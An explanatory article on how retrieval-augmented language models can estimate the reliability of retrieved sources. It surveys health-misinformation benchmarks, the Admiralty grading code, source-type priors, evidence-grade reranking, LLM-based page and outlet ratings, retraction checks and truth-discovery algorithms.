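# Source reliability assessment in retrieval-augmented language model answers

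## How a model answers from retrieved documents, and what reliability means

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents and a language model then uses them to write an answer. AI search engines work this way, as do many of the chatbots that companies run over their own files. Without documents, a model can draw only on what it remembers from training, which researchers call parametric knowledge. That knowledge stops at the date when training ended, and the model may fill gaps in it with fluent but invented claims. Retrieved documents can supply the missing information, but they can also introduce errors, and ordinary retrieval has no step that tells good documents from bad ones.

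### From question to cited answer

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, reduce the standard system to three parts: a database *D*, a retriever *R* and a language model *G*. Before anyone asks anything, the operator collects the documents and usually cuts them into passages, pieces short enough for several to fit into the model's input at once. When a question *q* arrives, the retriever gives the passages a relevance score, a number for how well each one matches the question, and keeps the *K* passages with the highest scores. Software then places those passages in the model's input next to the question, and the model writes its answer *ŷ*:

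*ŷ* = *G*(*q*, *R*(*q*, *D*))

Relevance scores come in two common types. BM25, an older formula still in wide use, counts the words that the question and the passage share, gives rare words more weight and corrects for the passage's length. Newer retrievers use a neural network to turn the question and each passage into long lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are, so "scald" can match "burn". Both methods compare a passage only with the question, so "Ice is good for burns" and "ice is bad for burns" will get nearly the same score.

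Many systems finish by attaching citations to the answer. A citation lets the reader find the passage behind a sentence, but it doesn't show that the passage is right. Hwang and colleagues point to a 2024 report that Perplexity, a commercial answer engine, had repeated misinformation from AI-generated spam blogs.

Answering from retrieved documents can go wrong even when no part of the system malfunctions, as a health question shows. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running programme in which research groups test search systems on shared tasks, ran a track on health misinformation. Clarke, Maistro and Smucker, in *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*, give this example of its questions: "Should I apply ice to a burn?" The organisers classed ice as unhelpful, based on a hospital system's page about burn treatment. Current British advice, in the NHS's *Burns and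 scalds*, is to hold the burn under cool running water for 20 minutes and to keep creams, oils and butter off it.

Suppose the database also holds a home-remedies blog that says, "Put ice on a burn right away. It stops the burning and takes the pain out." The passage contains every word of the search "put ice on a burn", so the retriever ranks it first. The model answers that ice is the right treatment and cites the blog. The answer is wrong, even though the retriever found the closest match, the model reported the passage faithfully, and the citation leads to the right page. A misleading passage, like this one, is fluent and relevant but supports a wrong answer.

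Human readers fall for such passages too. Under the track's assessing guidelines (TREC, 2021), assessors must therefore mark a page "very useful" if it directly addresses the treatment in question, even when they believe the advice is wrong or dangerous. The reasoning is that people who search for health advice do not recognise misinformation and so find it useful.

### Five properties that come apart

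Someone who asks whether the ice answer is "well supported" could be asking about the match between the passage and the question, the content of the passage, the blog's record, the claim about ice, or the model's certainty. Any one of these properties can be high while the rest are low.

Relevance is how closely a document matches the question. A forum thread titled "Should I put ice on a burn?" with no replies matches that question as well as almost any document could, but it contains no answer that could be true or false, and nobody with any standing wrote it. Relevance is also the easiest of the five to fake. Hwang and colleagues note that a hostile source can write documents that resemble the questions it is targeting, and a retriever that selects only by similarity will then pick them.

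Retrieved text is sufficient context, roughly, when it contains a plausible answer to the question, even a wrong one. The ice blog is clearly sufficient. So is an anonymous post recommending a bag of frozen peas for a scald, although BM25 would give it a low score because it shares almost no words with "put ice on a burn". The NHS page is relevant and comes from a reliable source, but it is less clearly sufficient because it never mentions ice. A careful reader can infer that cool water is the treatment and ice is not, but a system that needs an explicit statement about ice will not find one there.

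A source is whoever a document comes from. For Hwang and colleagues, this can be a single social media account, one politician's statements or a whole news website, depending on the application. They treat a source's reliability as the probability that a document from it is correct. A reliability score, whether for a source or a single document, estimates this kind of probability. It doesn't measure relevance, so the NHS would score just as well if the retriever had returned its hay fever page for a question about a burnt hand. The choice of unit matters because a single score for a whole newspaper averages its science reporting with its horoscopes.

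Reliability also differs from reputation. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) takes the term "source credibility" from communication research, where it means people's attitudes towards the source of a message. Presumed credibility rests on general assumptions about sources such as government offices, and reputed credibility rests on what third parties report. Both are beliefs about the source, which can be good evidence of how often it is right but can also be years out of date.

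Truth is a property of individual claims. For example, an anonymous commenter on a caramel recipe correctly warns another reader never to put ice on a sugar burn. The commenter has no known record, and a retriever that scores whole pages will pass over the comment because the page is about caramel.

Finally, confidence describes the model. It can be a percentage the model gives when asked how likely its answer is to be correct, or a figure that engineers compute from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. A model given only the empty forum thread may still answer from memory and put its confidence at 95%. Calibration is how closely such figures match how often the model is right, and it needs separate evidence. *Trusting Sources and Machines* (2026), a project on RAG for intelligence analysts, separates uncertainty about the origin and reliability of the retrieved documents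 from uncertainty about the model's synthesis of them.

### Reliable sources that are wrong, poor sources that are right

If reliability is a probability, a reliable source will still sometimes be wrong. A source that is right nine times in ten is wrong on about 20 of every 200 claims, and readers can't tell from its score which 20. The errors may be concentrated in new subjects, where the evidence is thin and people ask the most questions.

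On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization published a graphic, *FACT CHECK* (2020), stating that COVID-19 is not airborne and that the virus travels mainly in droplets too heavy to hang in the air. The virus does spread through the air. According to the timeline *Changing views of how COVID spreads*, reports in March already suggested this, but the WHO still emphasized droplets in a scientific brief of 9 July. Anyone scoring publishers for reliability in the spring of 2020 would have placed the WHO near the top, so a system that trusted the score would have answered incorrectly when asked whether COVID-19 is airborne.

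A source can also change so that its record no longer describes it. The 2021 TREC guidelines gave assessors cdc.gov, the site of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as the one named example of a site with high expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness. Until November 2025, the agency stated on its autism page that studies had shown "no link" between vaccines and autism. It then replaced that text with a statement that studies "have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy* called the earlier wording accurate and quoted doctors who had lost their trust in the agency. The CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* now describes "Vaccines do not cause autism" as a claim without an evidence base. *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes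 to Agency’s Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026) reported that a further revision in the summer of 2026 left that position in place. The web address and publisher have not changed, so a reliability score given to either in 2021 would still apply.

Errors of this sort do more damage because they appear in credible documents. The track's organisers accounted for this in their ranking of documents, which runs from 12 (very useful, correct, excellent credibility) down to −3. Greater credibility raises the rank of a correct document but lowers that of an incorrect one, so a wrong page with low credibility gets −1 and a wrong page with excellent credibility gets −3. *University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020* (2021), by a group that took part the year before, calls documents that are relevant, credible and incorrect "a serious threat for users".

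On the same scale, a correct page of low credibility gets 7 or 8, above a page of excellent credibility that takes no side on the treatment, which gets 5 or 6. The organisers could rank documents this way because they had already settled the right answer to each question. A RAG system answering a user's question cannot look up whether a claim is true, so it has to rely on the source's record.

### The Admiralty code

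Intelligence services faced this difficulty long before search engines existed. Their informants have track records, but any new report may depart from them. During the Second World War, the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division devised a two-part grade, with a letter for the source and a number for the item of information. NATO later adopted it. The definitions below follow the 2003 NATO text that Dragos reproduces in *STANAG 2511*.

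| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: tried and trusted | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable: successful in the past, with some doubt in a particular case | 2 | Probably true: independence uncertain, but earlier reports make it likely |
| C | Fairly reliable: occasional past use, some confidence | 3 | Possibly true: little confirmation, but no conflict with known behaviour |
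| D | Not usually reliable: wrong more often than not | 4 | Doubtful: tends to conflict with earlier reports |
| E | Unreliable: unworthy of any confidence on its past record | 5 | Improbable: positively contradicts earlier reports |
| F | No basis for a judgement: never used before | 6 | No basis for a judgement: nothing to compare it with |

NATO's text requires graders to consider the source, graded by a letter, independently of the information, graded by a number. In its example, one "usually reliable" source provides a report rated B2 and another rated B6. By these definitions, the CDC's new wording on autism would get a 4 or a 5 whatever the agency's letter, because it conflicts with what the agency and others had reported before. Graders find it hard to keep the two ratings separate. They mostly assign matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3, which suggests that the letter influences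 the number.

The grades F and 6 matter for designing a reliability score because they mean that reliability or accuracy cannot be judged. An informant nobody has used before gets an F, whereas an E means the source is considered unreliable. Most websites are like that new informant. A single score between 0 and 1 cannot express this distinction, since 0.5 might mean a long and mixed record or no record at all.

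The number is also limited because it measures agreement with other reports, which may be wrong. A correct report that contradicts what everyone believed will get a 5 at first. Even the top grade depends on the confirming report having a separate origin, which is hard to check on the web, where one page may be a copy of another.

(The vocabulary is a trap here. In the code, "credibility" belongs to the information. In the TREC guidelines it belongs to the document and its publisher, which is closer to what the code's letter measures.)

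### Answering, hedging and abstaining

When a system detects that its support is weak, it can hedge or abstain. Hedging means answering while saying how uncertain the answer is or how weak its support is, as in "Probably not; the only page I found that recommends ice is a personal blog." Abstaining means declining to answer. Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers, including with hedged answers, so a system that answers 70 questions out of 100 and abstains on the other 30 has a coverage of 70%. (Hwang and colleagues use "coverage" to mean the probability that a source has documents relevant to a question.) Coverage matters because a system can avoid every error by never answering, but nobody would want to use it.

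How much coverage a system should give up depends on how harmful its errors are. A question is high-stakes when a wrong answer is much worse than no answer. Suppose a system answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and gains 1 point for each right answer. If the questions are film trivia and each error loses 1 point, the total is 60. If they concern medicines and each error loses 9 points, the 20 errors lose 180 points and the total is −100, so the system would have done better to answer none of them. Clarke and colleagues similarly rank useless health pages above incorrect ones, scoring a page of no use to the searcher at 0 and every incorrect page below 0.

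Reliability can affect the answer about the burn only if three requirements are met in turn. First, a person or program must score the blog and the hospital page. Those scores must then affect the model's input, either by changing which passages it receives or by appearing beside them. Finally, the system needs a rule for using the passages and scores to decide whether to answer, hedge or abstain.

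## Rating the publisher, the study or the page

A system can rate the reliability of the home-remedies blog or the hospital's page on burns by the type of publisher, by the type of study behind a medical claim, or by having a language model read the page. All three methods rely on visible features that tend to accompany accurate information, such as a government address or a randomised trial. Other methods infer reliability from agreement among sources.

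### A fixed prior for each type of source

The cheapest method is to write down one number for each type of source before any question arrives. Statisticians call such a number a prior, because it is an estimate made before anyone looks at the particular case. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply the prior into the relevance score:

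score(*q*, *d*) = sim(*q*, *d*) × λ(*s*)

Here sim(*q*, *d*) is the similarity between the question and the document, and λ(*s*) is the prior for source type *s*. For health questions they chose these values:

| Type of source | Prior |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation's report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
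| AI-generated | 0.30 |

The researchers assumed the values and had no data to support them. Similarity is not a probability, and a document with half the similarity of another is not half as likely to be useful. If similarity were the probability that a document is relevant, and the prior were the probability that it is correct, their product would be the probability that it is both, provided that relevance and correctness were independent.

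Multiplying similarity by the prior can therefore rank the wrong document first. Suppose someone asks how long to hold a burn under the tap. A first-aid instructor's blog answers the question and has a similarity of 0.9 and a prior of 0.5, so it scores 0.45. A national guideline on dressing surgical wounds doesn't answer it and has a similarity of only 0.5, but its prior of 1.0 gives it a score of 0.50, and it ranks first. With these priors, the guideline ranks above the blog whenever its similarity is more than half the blog's. This condition is easy to meet because the first search selects candidates by similarity, so their scores tend to be close.

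Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the formula on 120 health documents, including ten misleading ones written for the test. They asked ten questions on subjects such as vaccine safety and drug interactions. For each question, an initial search collected 15 candidates, the formula reordered them, and the system kept the top five. Precision@5, the share of those five that were relevant, rose from 0.48 to 0.72, or from 24 relevant results out of 50 to 36.

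A document counted as relevant if it was on topic, whatever its source and whether or not its claims were right. The reliability score most likely improved relevance because the on-topic documents in this small collection came mostly from highly rated types of source. The measure closest to reliability, the share of misleading documents, changed much less. They took 16 of the 50 places before reordering and 14 afterwards (0.32 to 0.28), becoming less common for four questions and more common for two. The study used only ten questions, and the researchers ran no significance test.

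The drop is small given that the test favoured the method. Every misleading document was labelled "AI-generated" or "user-generated", so the formula gave it a prior of 0.40 at most. An AI-generated page with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.27, and a peer-reviewed paper outranks it with a similarity of only 0.29. The remaining misleading pages probably kept their places because too few of the 15 candidates came from better types of source, and reordering cannot add documents that the first search missed.

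The method also works only where metadata (the labels attached to a document, as opposed to its text) identifies poor sources, and few spam sites on the open web label themselves as AI-generated. When the researchers gave misleading documents the label of a better source, the formula had more trouble keeping them out.

The exact numbers also matter. On four of the questions, the researchers varied the distance between the highest and lowest priors. A distance of 0.25 raised precision from 0.50 to 0.55, while distances of 0.65 and 0.89 both raised it to 0.80. If the outcome depends this much on made-up numbers, it would be better to learn them from data.

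### Evidence grades in medicine

Ratings of medical sources can start from the ranking used in evidence-based medicine, the practice of basing treatment on the best available research. This ranking orders types of study by how well they guard against error. A systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question, ranks above a single randomised trial. A randomised trial ranks above a cohort study, which follows groups of people without randomly assigning treatment. An evidence grade turns this order into a label that a program can use.

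Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence-Based Medicine to Knowledge Graph*, built a system called SR-RAG for questions about sports rehabilitation. They read the abstract of every document and gave it a grade: A for guidelines and expert consensus, B for systematic reviews and meta-analyses, C for randomised trials, D for cohort studies and E for other research. Their ranking method, Bayesian Evidence Tier Reranking (BETR), adds a penalty for the grade where Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon multiply:

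*r* = *a* · *s* + *u*(grade)

The relevance score *s* comes from a neural network and has no fixed upper or lower limit. The factor *a* rescales it. The term *u* is 0 for grade A and never rises from one grade to the next.

BETR learns *a* and the penalties from pairs of passages. For each training question, one passage in the pair supports the reference answer and the other, from the same search, does not. The model gives the probability that the supporting passage should rank higher as

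*P* = σ(*a* · Δ*s* + *u*(grade of the supporting passage) − *u*(grade of the other))

where Δ*s* is the difference in relevance and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training looks for the values that make the observed preferences most probable. It also pulls every penalty towards zero, so that grades count only as far as the data support them. From 983 questions, Zhang and colleagues obtained *a* = 1.035 and values of *u* of −0.129 for B, −0.258 for C, −0.386 for D and −0.515 for E.

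Suppose someone asks which exercises help after an ankle sprain. A guideline (grade A) has a relevance of 2.0, and a cohort study (grade D) has a relevance of 2.2.

- Guideline: 1.035 × 2.0 + 0 = 2.07
- Cohort study: 1.035 × 2.2 − 0.386 = 1.89

The guideline ranks first because of its higher grade, despite being slightly less relevant. If the cohort study had tested the exact exercise the user asked about and had a relevance of 3.0, its score would be 1.035 × 3.0 − 0.386 = 2.72, and it would rank first because of its relevance. With these two grades, the cohort study overtakes the guideline when its relevance is more than 0.37 higher, and a lead of more than 0.5 in relevance outweighs any difference in grade. Because the grade adjustment is added, a high grade can raise a source's score by only a limited amount, which protects against the off-topic guideline in the tap example.

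Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of ranking passages on 327 questions kept out of training. Supporting passages ranked above the others in 52.3% of pairs when ranked by relevance alone, 58.6% with a hand-set penalty that grew by the same amount at each grade, and 64.1% with BETR. The researchers conclude that learned penalties are better than hand-set ones.

That is hard to explain from their own figures. BETR's learned penalties also grow by a constant step of about 0.129 per grade. Dividing the formula by *a* leaves the order of the passages unchanged and shows that BETR ranks by relevance minus 0.124 per grade. The hand-set version has the same form, with a step size the researchers had tuned on separate questions, so the two rankings can differ only in the size of the step. On this evidence, the step size matters, but learning a separate penalty for each grade gained nothing.

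An ablation, in which researchers remove one part of a system and test the rest, shows how much BETR did for the finished answers:

| Measure | SR-RAG | Without BETR |
|---|---|---|
| Share of supporting passages found in the top ten | 0.812 | 0.810 |
| Coverage of the facts in the reference answer | 0.830 | 0.822 |
| Faithfulness to the retrieved text | 0.819 | 0.818 |
| Match on patients, treatment, comparison, outcome and time | 0.788 | 0.768 |

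BETR changed the order of the passages but hardly changed the answers. The best rival system scored 0.678 on the last measure, so BETR accounts for about 0.02 of SR-RAG's 0.11 lead. Removing the clinical categories SR-RAG uses to organise its documents lowered the score more than four times as much as removing BETR did. None of these measures shows whether the answers became truer, since the reference answers came from the same graded literature.

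BETR also grades only the type of study, so a badly run randomised trial gets the same C as a good one, a limitation that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. In *META-RAG*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) try to assess the quality of each study. Their system borrows from meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of separate studies, and scores each article in stages.

It begins with reliability. An article gets 1 to 7 points for its publication type. The most recent articles get one more point, and older ones get smaller bonuses. A language model then answers three questions about the study's methods, on topics such as randomisation, missing data and bias.

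The next stage deals with heterogeneity, the extent to which studies disagree. For each possible answer to the question, the language model marks every article as supporting it, opposing it or irrelevant. The system then calculates how much removing each article would reduce the disagreement. It discards an article if the reduction would be large and the article's reliability is low, so a reliable article stays even if it disagrees with the others. The calculation is cruder than a meta-analysis, which gives more weight to more precise studies. Most of the articles report no standard error, so META-RAG assumes the same one for all of them and gives a trial of 20 patients as much weight as a trial of 20,000.

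Finally, the language model compares the patient in the question with the people, treatment and outcomes in the study. This gives an applicability score *T*, which Sun and colleagues combine with the reliability score *r*:

*S* = *r*² · *T*

Zhang and colleagues object that hand-set formulas of this kind have no theoretical justification and cannot adapt to a different field. The choice to square reliability, for example, can determine whether a patient's doctor sees the more rigorous study or the more applicable one. A study with a reliability of 6 that only half fits the patient (*T* = 0.5) scores 18, while a study with a reliability of 4 that fits completely (*T* = 1) scores 16. Without the square, the scores would be 3 and 4, and the order would reverse. BETR addresses only part of the objection, because its designers fixed the order of the grades by hand and training could not have changed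 it.

Sun and colleagues' ablation suggests that applicability deserves more weight than their formula gives it. With Llama 3.0 8B, a small model, the full system answered 44.0% of medical exam questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 40.0% without the reliability stage, 38.7% without the heterogeneity stage and 34.7% without the applicability stage. Each figure is the best result from giving the model between one and four articles. The results are noisy, and with two articles, the version without reliability scores did better than the full system.

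A larger test used 5,000 questions and the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. The model answered 62.1% correctly without retrieved articles. Its accuracy fell to 60.3% with retrieved articles in random order and rose to 64.3% with META-RAG's selection. Sun and colleagues expect little benefit for stronger models, some of which already answer more than 90% of these questions correctly.

A system can also use evidence grades during training. In *Med-R3* (Lu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a language model grades each retrieved document from level 1 (best) to level 6. The system being trained gets 6 points for a level 1 document, 5 for level 2 and so on, and its reward is the average over the documents. It thus learns to write searches that find stronger studies. This scale is also set by hand, and it treats the difference between levels 1 and 2 as equal to the difference between levels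 5 and 6.

### A language model that rates the page

Most web pages are not studies and have no evidence grade, but a language model can score any page against written criteria. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to score the pages that AI systems cite. The model Qwen-Plus rates each page from 1 to 5 on eight criteria. To check its scores, two graduate students scored 45 pages by hand. The last column gives the average distance between the model's scores and theirs.

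| Criterion | What earns a 5 | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Content relevance | A full answer, with no need to search further | 0.56 |
| Factual accuracy | Claims backed by primary sources | 0.37 |
| Objectivity | Neutral tone and several viewpoints | 0.50 |
| Freshness | A date or update within the past 6 to 12 months | 0.91 |
| Author accountability | A named author with checkable credentials | 0.44 |
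| Ownership accountability | Open details of address, leaders and funding | 0.54 |
| Domain authority | A government, university, major news or long-established site | 0.41 |
| Layout clarity | No intrusive advertising | 0.46 |

Jin and colleagues' figures show errors of more than half a point on three criteria, the largest being almost a full point for freshness, although they write that the errors stay within half a point on every criterion. The true errors may be larger, because the examples used to teach the evaluator how to score came from the same 45 pages.

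The criteria mostly describe what a trustworthy page looks like. Even the score for factual accuracy depends largely on what a page cites. Every address ending in .gov or .edu automatically gets a 5 for domain authority, so the CDC's current page on autism would too. Some of the criteria have a circular origin. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) studied which features language models associate with credible news sites. Jin and colleagues cite that work to support their criteria for authors and owners, so a model is partly scoring pages on features that other models already favoured.

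The overall score is a weighted average in which relevance, accuracy and objectivity each count one and a half times as much as any other criterion. Accuracy therefore makes up only 16% of the total. A page could get the lowest mark for accuracy, which is reserved for claims that are "demonstrably false, dangerous, or debunked", and still score 87 out of 100 if it had full marks on everything else.

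That is more than the average for all but one of the systems Jin and colleagues tested. They put 100 questions, including shopping queries and disputed claims, to 12 systems available in January 2026 and scored the 3,996 pages the systems returned.

| Rank | System | Average source score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5 | 89.1 |
| 2 | Grok-4.1-Fast | 83.4 |
| 3 | Gensee (search tool) | 81.8 |
| 4 | GPT-4o | 81.5 |
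| 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.3 |
| 6 | Exa (search tool) | 80.1 |
| 7 | Google Search | 79.9 |
| 8 | Gemini 3 Pro | 79.4 |
| 9 | Gemini 3 Flash | 79.0 |
| 10 | Perplexity Sonar Pro | 78.5 |
| 11 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.3 |
| 12 | Tavily (search tool) | 78.3 |

GPT-5 leads because of the authority, accuracy and neutrality of its sources. It scored slightly below an ordinary Google search on relevance. The systems ranked 2 to 12 are within about five points of each other, so small changes in the weights could reorder them. The paper's corresponding author also works for GenseeAI, the company behind the third-ranked tool.

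Good sources did not guarantee good answers either. On the benchmark's multi-step factual questions, GPT-5 matched the reference answer exactly 18% of the time. GPT-4o ranked fourth for its sources but matched the reference answer only 5% of the time, the lowest rate of the nine systems compared.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether better search can replace more reasoning. They connected two versions of DeepSeek 3.2, one that reasons step by step before answering and one that does not, to Gensee and then to Tavily. The version without reasoning scored 75.99 with Gensee and 70.09 with Tavily, while the reasoning version scored 74.10 and 75.82, respectively. The researchers conclude that high-quality search can replace advanced reasoning and even outperform it.

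That claim rests on a margin of 0.17 points, and the top two switch places when the weights from the main ranking are applied to the published scores for each criterion. The simpler model with Gensee then scores 85.4, and the reasoning model with Tavily scores 85.6. Under both sets of totals, better search raised the simpler model's score by about six points and slightly lowered the reasoning model's. In a shopping query that the researchers followed step by step, the simpler model relied on Tavily's one-sided results, while the reasoning model detected that some of the user's requirements were missing and searched again.

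### Ratings of news outlets

For news, an operator can buy scores from professional raters of news outlets. The best known include Media Bias/Fact Check and NewsGuard. NewsGuard's journalists apply nine criteria and give each site a score from 0 to 100. Sibarium (2026) reports in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* that NewsGuard began offering its ratings to AI companies in machine-readable form in February 2023. NewsGuard also has its own AI product, which it says answers only from 12,000 publishers that its journalists have vetted. This is the strictest possible source prior, with a value of 1 for publishers on the list and 0 for all others.

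In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of expert ratings of news sites, found that they matched closely, and merged them into one list of 11,520 sites. Agreement makes the ratings more usable, but raters with the same standards will agree whether or not those standards predict accuracy.

Critics dispute the standards. Writing for a conservative media-criticism site, Vazquez (2023) reported in *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets* that NewsGuard rated liberal outlets 25 points higher on average than right-leaning ones. A biased rater would produce such a gap, but so would a fair one if the right-leaning outlets published more errors or disclosed less about themselves.

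ScienceBlog's *Fact-Checker Bias Claims Debunked* reports that the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, examined more than 11,000 sources in nine countries. The study found no bias against conservative outlets in NewsGuard's ratings. In the Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets*, a researcher explains that small, strongly partisan sites tend to lack the editorial practices and transparency that NewsGuard's criteria reward. This explains the low scores, but a site can name its owners, publish a corrections policy and still be wrong, so it remains unclear how well the scores measure reliability. Sibarium, writing for a conservative news site, complains that NewsGuard rates Chinese propaganda as more reliable than many American outlets.

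Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026) reports that NewsGuard sued the US Federal Trade Commission after a quarrel over NewsGuard's rating of Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster. In a later hearing, appeal judges pressed NewsGuard's lawyer on what harm the agency's actions had done, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. An AI company that builds NewsGuard's ratings into its product also takes on the dispute over them.

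A more practical problem is coverage, because the published ratings centre on English-language media, especially American outlets. Science Feedback, whose *Consensus Credibility Scores* project puts several lists onto one scale, notes that the rater Ad Fontes Media focuses mainly on the United States. A list can also miss differences between pages on the same site. The project gives the maximum score to all 892 sites from a ranking of the world's leading universities, which would cover a student's personal page as well as a medical school's.

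A language model could fill the gaps by rating outlets that no human has rated. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, whose final version dates from 2025, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in this role. They gave each model the web addresses of 7,523 news sites, one at a time and with no other information. The model had to return a rating between 0 and 1, or −1 if it had no knowledge of the site. (This tests the ratings a model gives when asked, which may differ from the preferences it shows when it uses sources in an answer.)

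They compared the ratings with Lin and colleagues' list, using a correlation that is 1 when two raters rank the sites in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.79 between two models but only 0.50 between models and human experts. Taking a vote among several models would therefore help little, since they mostly make the same mistakes.

Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for aldf.org, the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. Larger models more often returned −1 for sites they did not know, while smaller ones tended to rate them anyway. All nine models also favoured liberal outlets by default, and telling a model that it was a Republican or a Democrat shifted its ratings towards outlets on that side.

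The match with experts was no better outside the United States. Prama and Islam (2025), in *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, repeated the test with that country's 20 most popular outlets. These are the best-known outlets in Bangladesh, so they should be the easiest for a model to rate. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.72 with each other and 0.45 with those of local journalism experts. Most of the models favoured the Awami League, one of the country's main parties.

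### Unknown sources, retracted papers and outdated pages

Sources with no track record, retracted papers and outdated pages cause problems for all of these methods, though in different ways.

| Method | Unknown source | Retracted paper | Outdated page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-type prior | Gets 0.35, less than a forum post | Keeps 0.95 as a peer-reviewed paper | No date in the formula |
| BETR | Falls into grade E if it fits no other type | Keeps the grade of its study type | A replaced guideline keeps grade A |
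| META-RAG | Little known about the study's methods, so little to score | Can keep the points for its publication type | Loses at most one point for age |
| SourceBench | Loses marks for missing details about its owner | No criterion asks about retraction | A recent "last updated" date earns a 5 |
| Outlet rating | No score, so the operator must invent one | The score belongs to the publisher | Old and new articles score the same |
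| Model rating an outlet | May confuse it with another organisation | The rating covers the whole site | The rating may rest on old training data |

Most of these methods give a low score to a source with no record, whereas the Admiralty code distinguishes no record from a bad one. The −1 in Yang and Menczer's test preserves this distinction, provided that the software treats it as a separate answer rather than a score below 0. A system could then look for a second source or tell the user that it has no information about the first. Allowing this answer reduces coverage, since only 41% of the sites received a rating from all nine models.

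Retraction is the clearest case of a source keeping a good score after the evidence for it is gone. When a journal retracts a paper, the journal, the type of study and the original text all stay the same. A model might still have learned of the retraction in training. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested this by giving three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 papers that had attracted wide attention before they were retracted. GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of the papers as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. All three missed the same 125 papers. The retractions dated from before October 2023, well within the models' training data, and the papers were well known, so models would presumably do worse on obscure ones.

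When the models read full articles, they raised false alarms in about one in 900 answers. But they often invented reasons for their correct answers, and DeepSeek once reported no sign of retraction in an article whose title began with "RETRACTED".

Asking a model to look for mistakes in the paper does not solve the problem. When Thelwall asked Gemma whether published articles contained clear errors of method, it answered yes for at least 97% of the articles it judged in every journal tested, so its answers cannot pick out the papers that deserve to fail. The practical remedy is to look up each paper in a current list of retractions before scoring it, which needs no judgement from a model. This lookup has to be repeated, because a journal may retract a paper years after the system has stored it.

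Outdated pages are harder, because no list records them. Zhang and colleagues mention the well-known formula that puts a person's maximum heart rate at 220 minus their age. The latest edition of a leading American guideline on exercise has replaced it with another method for judging whether the heart responds normally. BETR gives both editions an A because both are guidelines, so the one that matches the question's wording more closely will rank first. A user who asks about "220 minus age" is likely to get the old edition.

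Dates help only if they show when somebody last checked the content. SourceBench instructs evaluators to give full marks for freshness to a page written in 2012 and updated in 2025, but the update may have changed only a menu or a misspelling. A page can also keep a false claim when it is updated, as the CDC's autism page did in its 2026 revision, and still earn a 5 for freshness.

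## Estimating reliability from agreement among sources

An operator who has no ratings and no fact-checker can still estimate the reliability of sources by comparing their answers. If ten websites answer the same hundred questions and one keeps contradicting the other nine, that one is probably wrong most often. This reasoning is circular, because judging the sources requires knowing the right answers, which in turn depends on knowing which sources to trust. Truth discovery methods deal with this by starting with a guess at each source's reliability, using it to estimate the answers, using those answers to improve the guess, and repeating until the estimates stop changing.

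### From disagreeing raters to web pages

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a model for raters who label the same items and disagree. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (Li and Yu, 2014) explains that each rater has a table of probabilities for how often they label a sheep as a sheep, a sheep as a dog, and so on. The algorithm can start with the majority's labels, estimate every rater's table from them, use the tables to revise the labels, and repeat the last two steps. A simpler version gives each rater a single accuracy, *w*, and assumes that a rater who makes a mistake is equally likely to choose any of the wrong labels.

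Yin, Han and Yu's TruthFinder (2007) applied the same circular reasoning to websites. It treats a site as trustworthy if its facts are credible, and a fact as credible if trustworthy sites state it.

In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) applied the idea to 2.8 billion claims that software had extracted from web pages, each in a three-part form such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). In the basic version of their method, every source starts with an accuracy *A* of 0.8. The model assumes that a source gives the true value with probability *A* and each of *n* possible false values with probability (1 − *A*)/*n*. Bayes' rule turns the sources' claims into a probability for each value, and a source's new accuracy is the average probability of its claims. The full version also estimates how often the software misread a page, so that sites aren't blamed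 for extraction errors.

The researchers scored 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. They checked 100 of the sites with trust scores above 0.9 by hand and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of a page's standing based on the links to it. Popular gossip sites had high PageRank scores but trust scores in the bottom half. Comparing facts found accurate sites that few people link to, which a list of well-known publishers would leave out.

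### RA-RAG step by step

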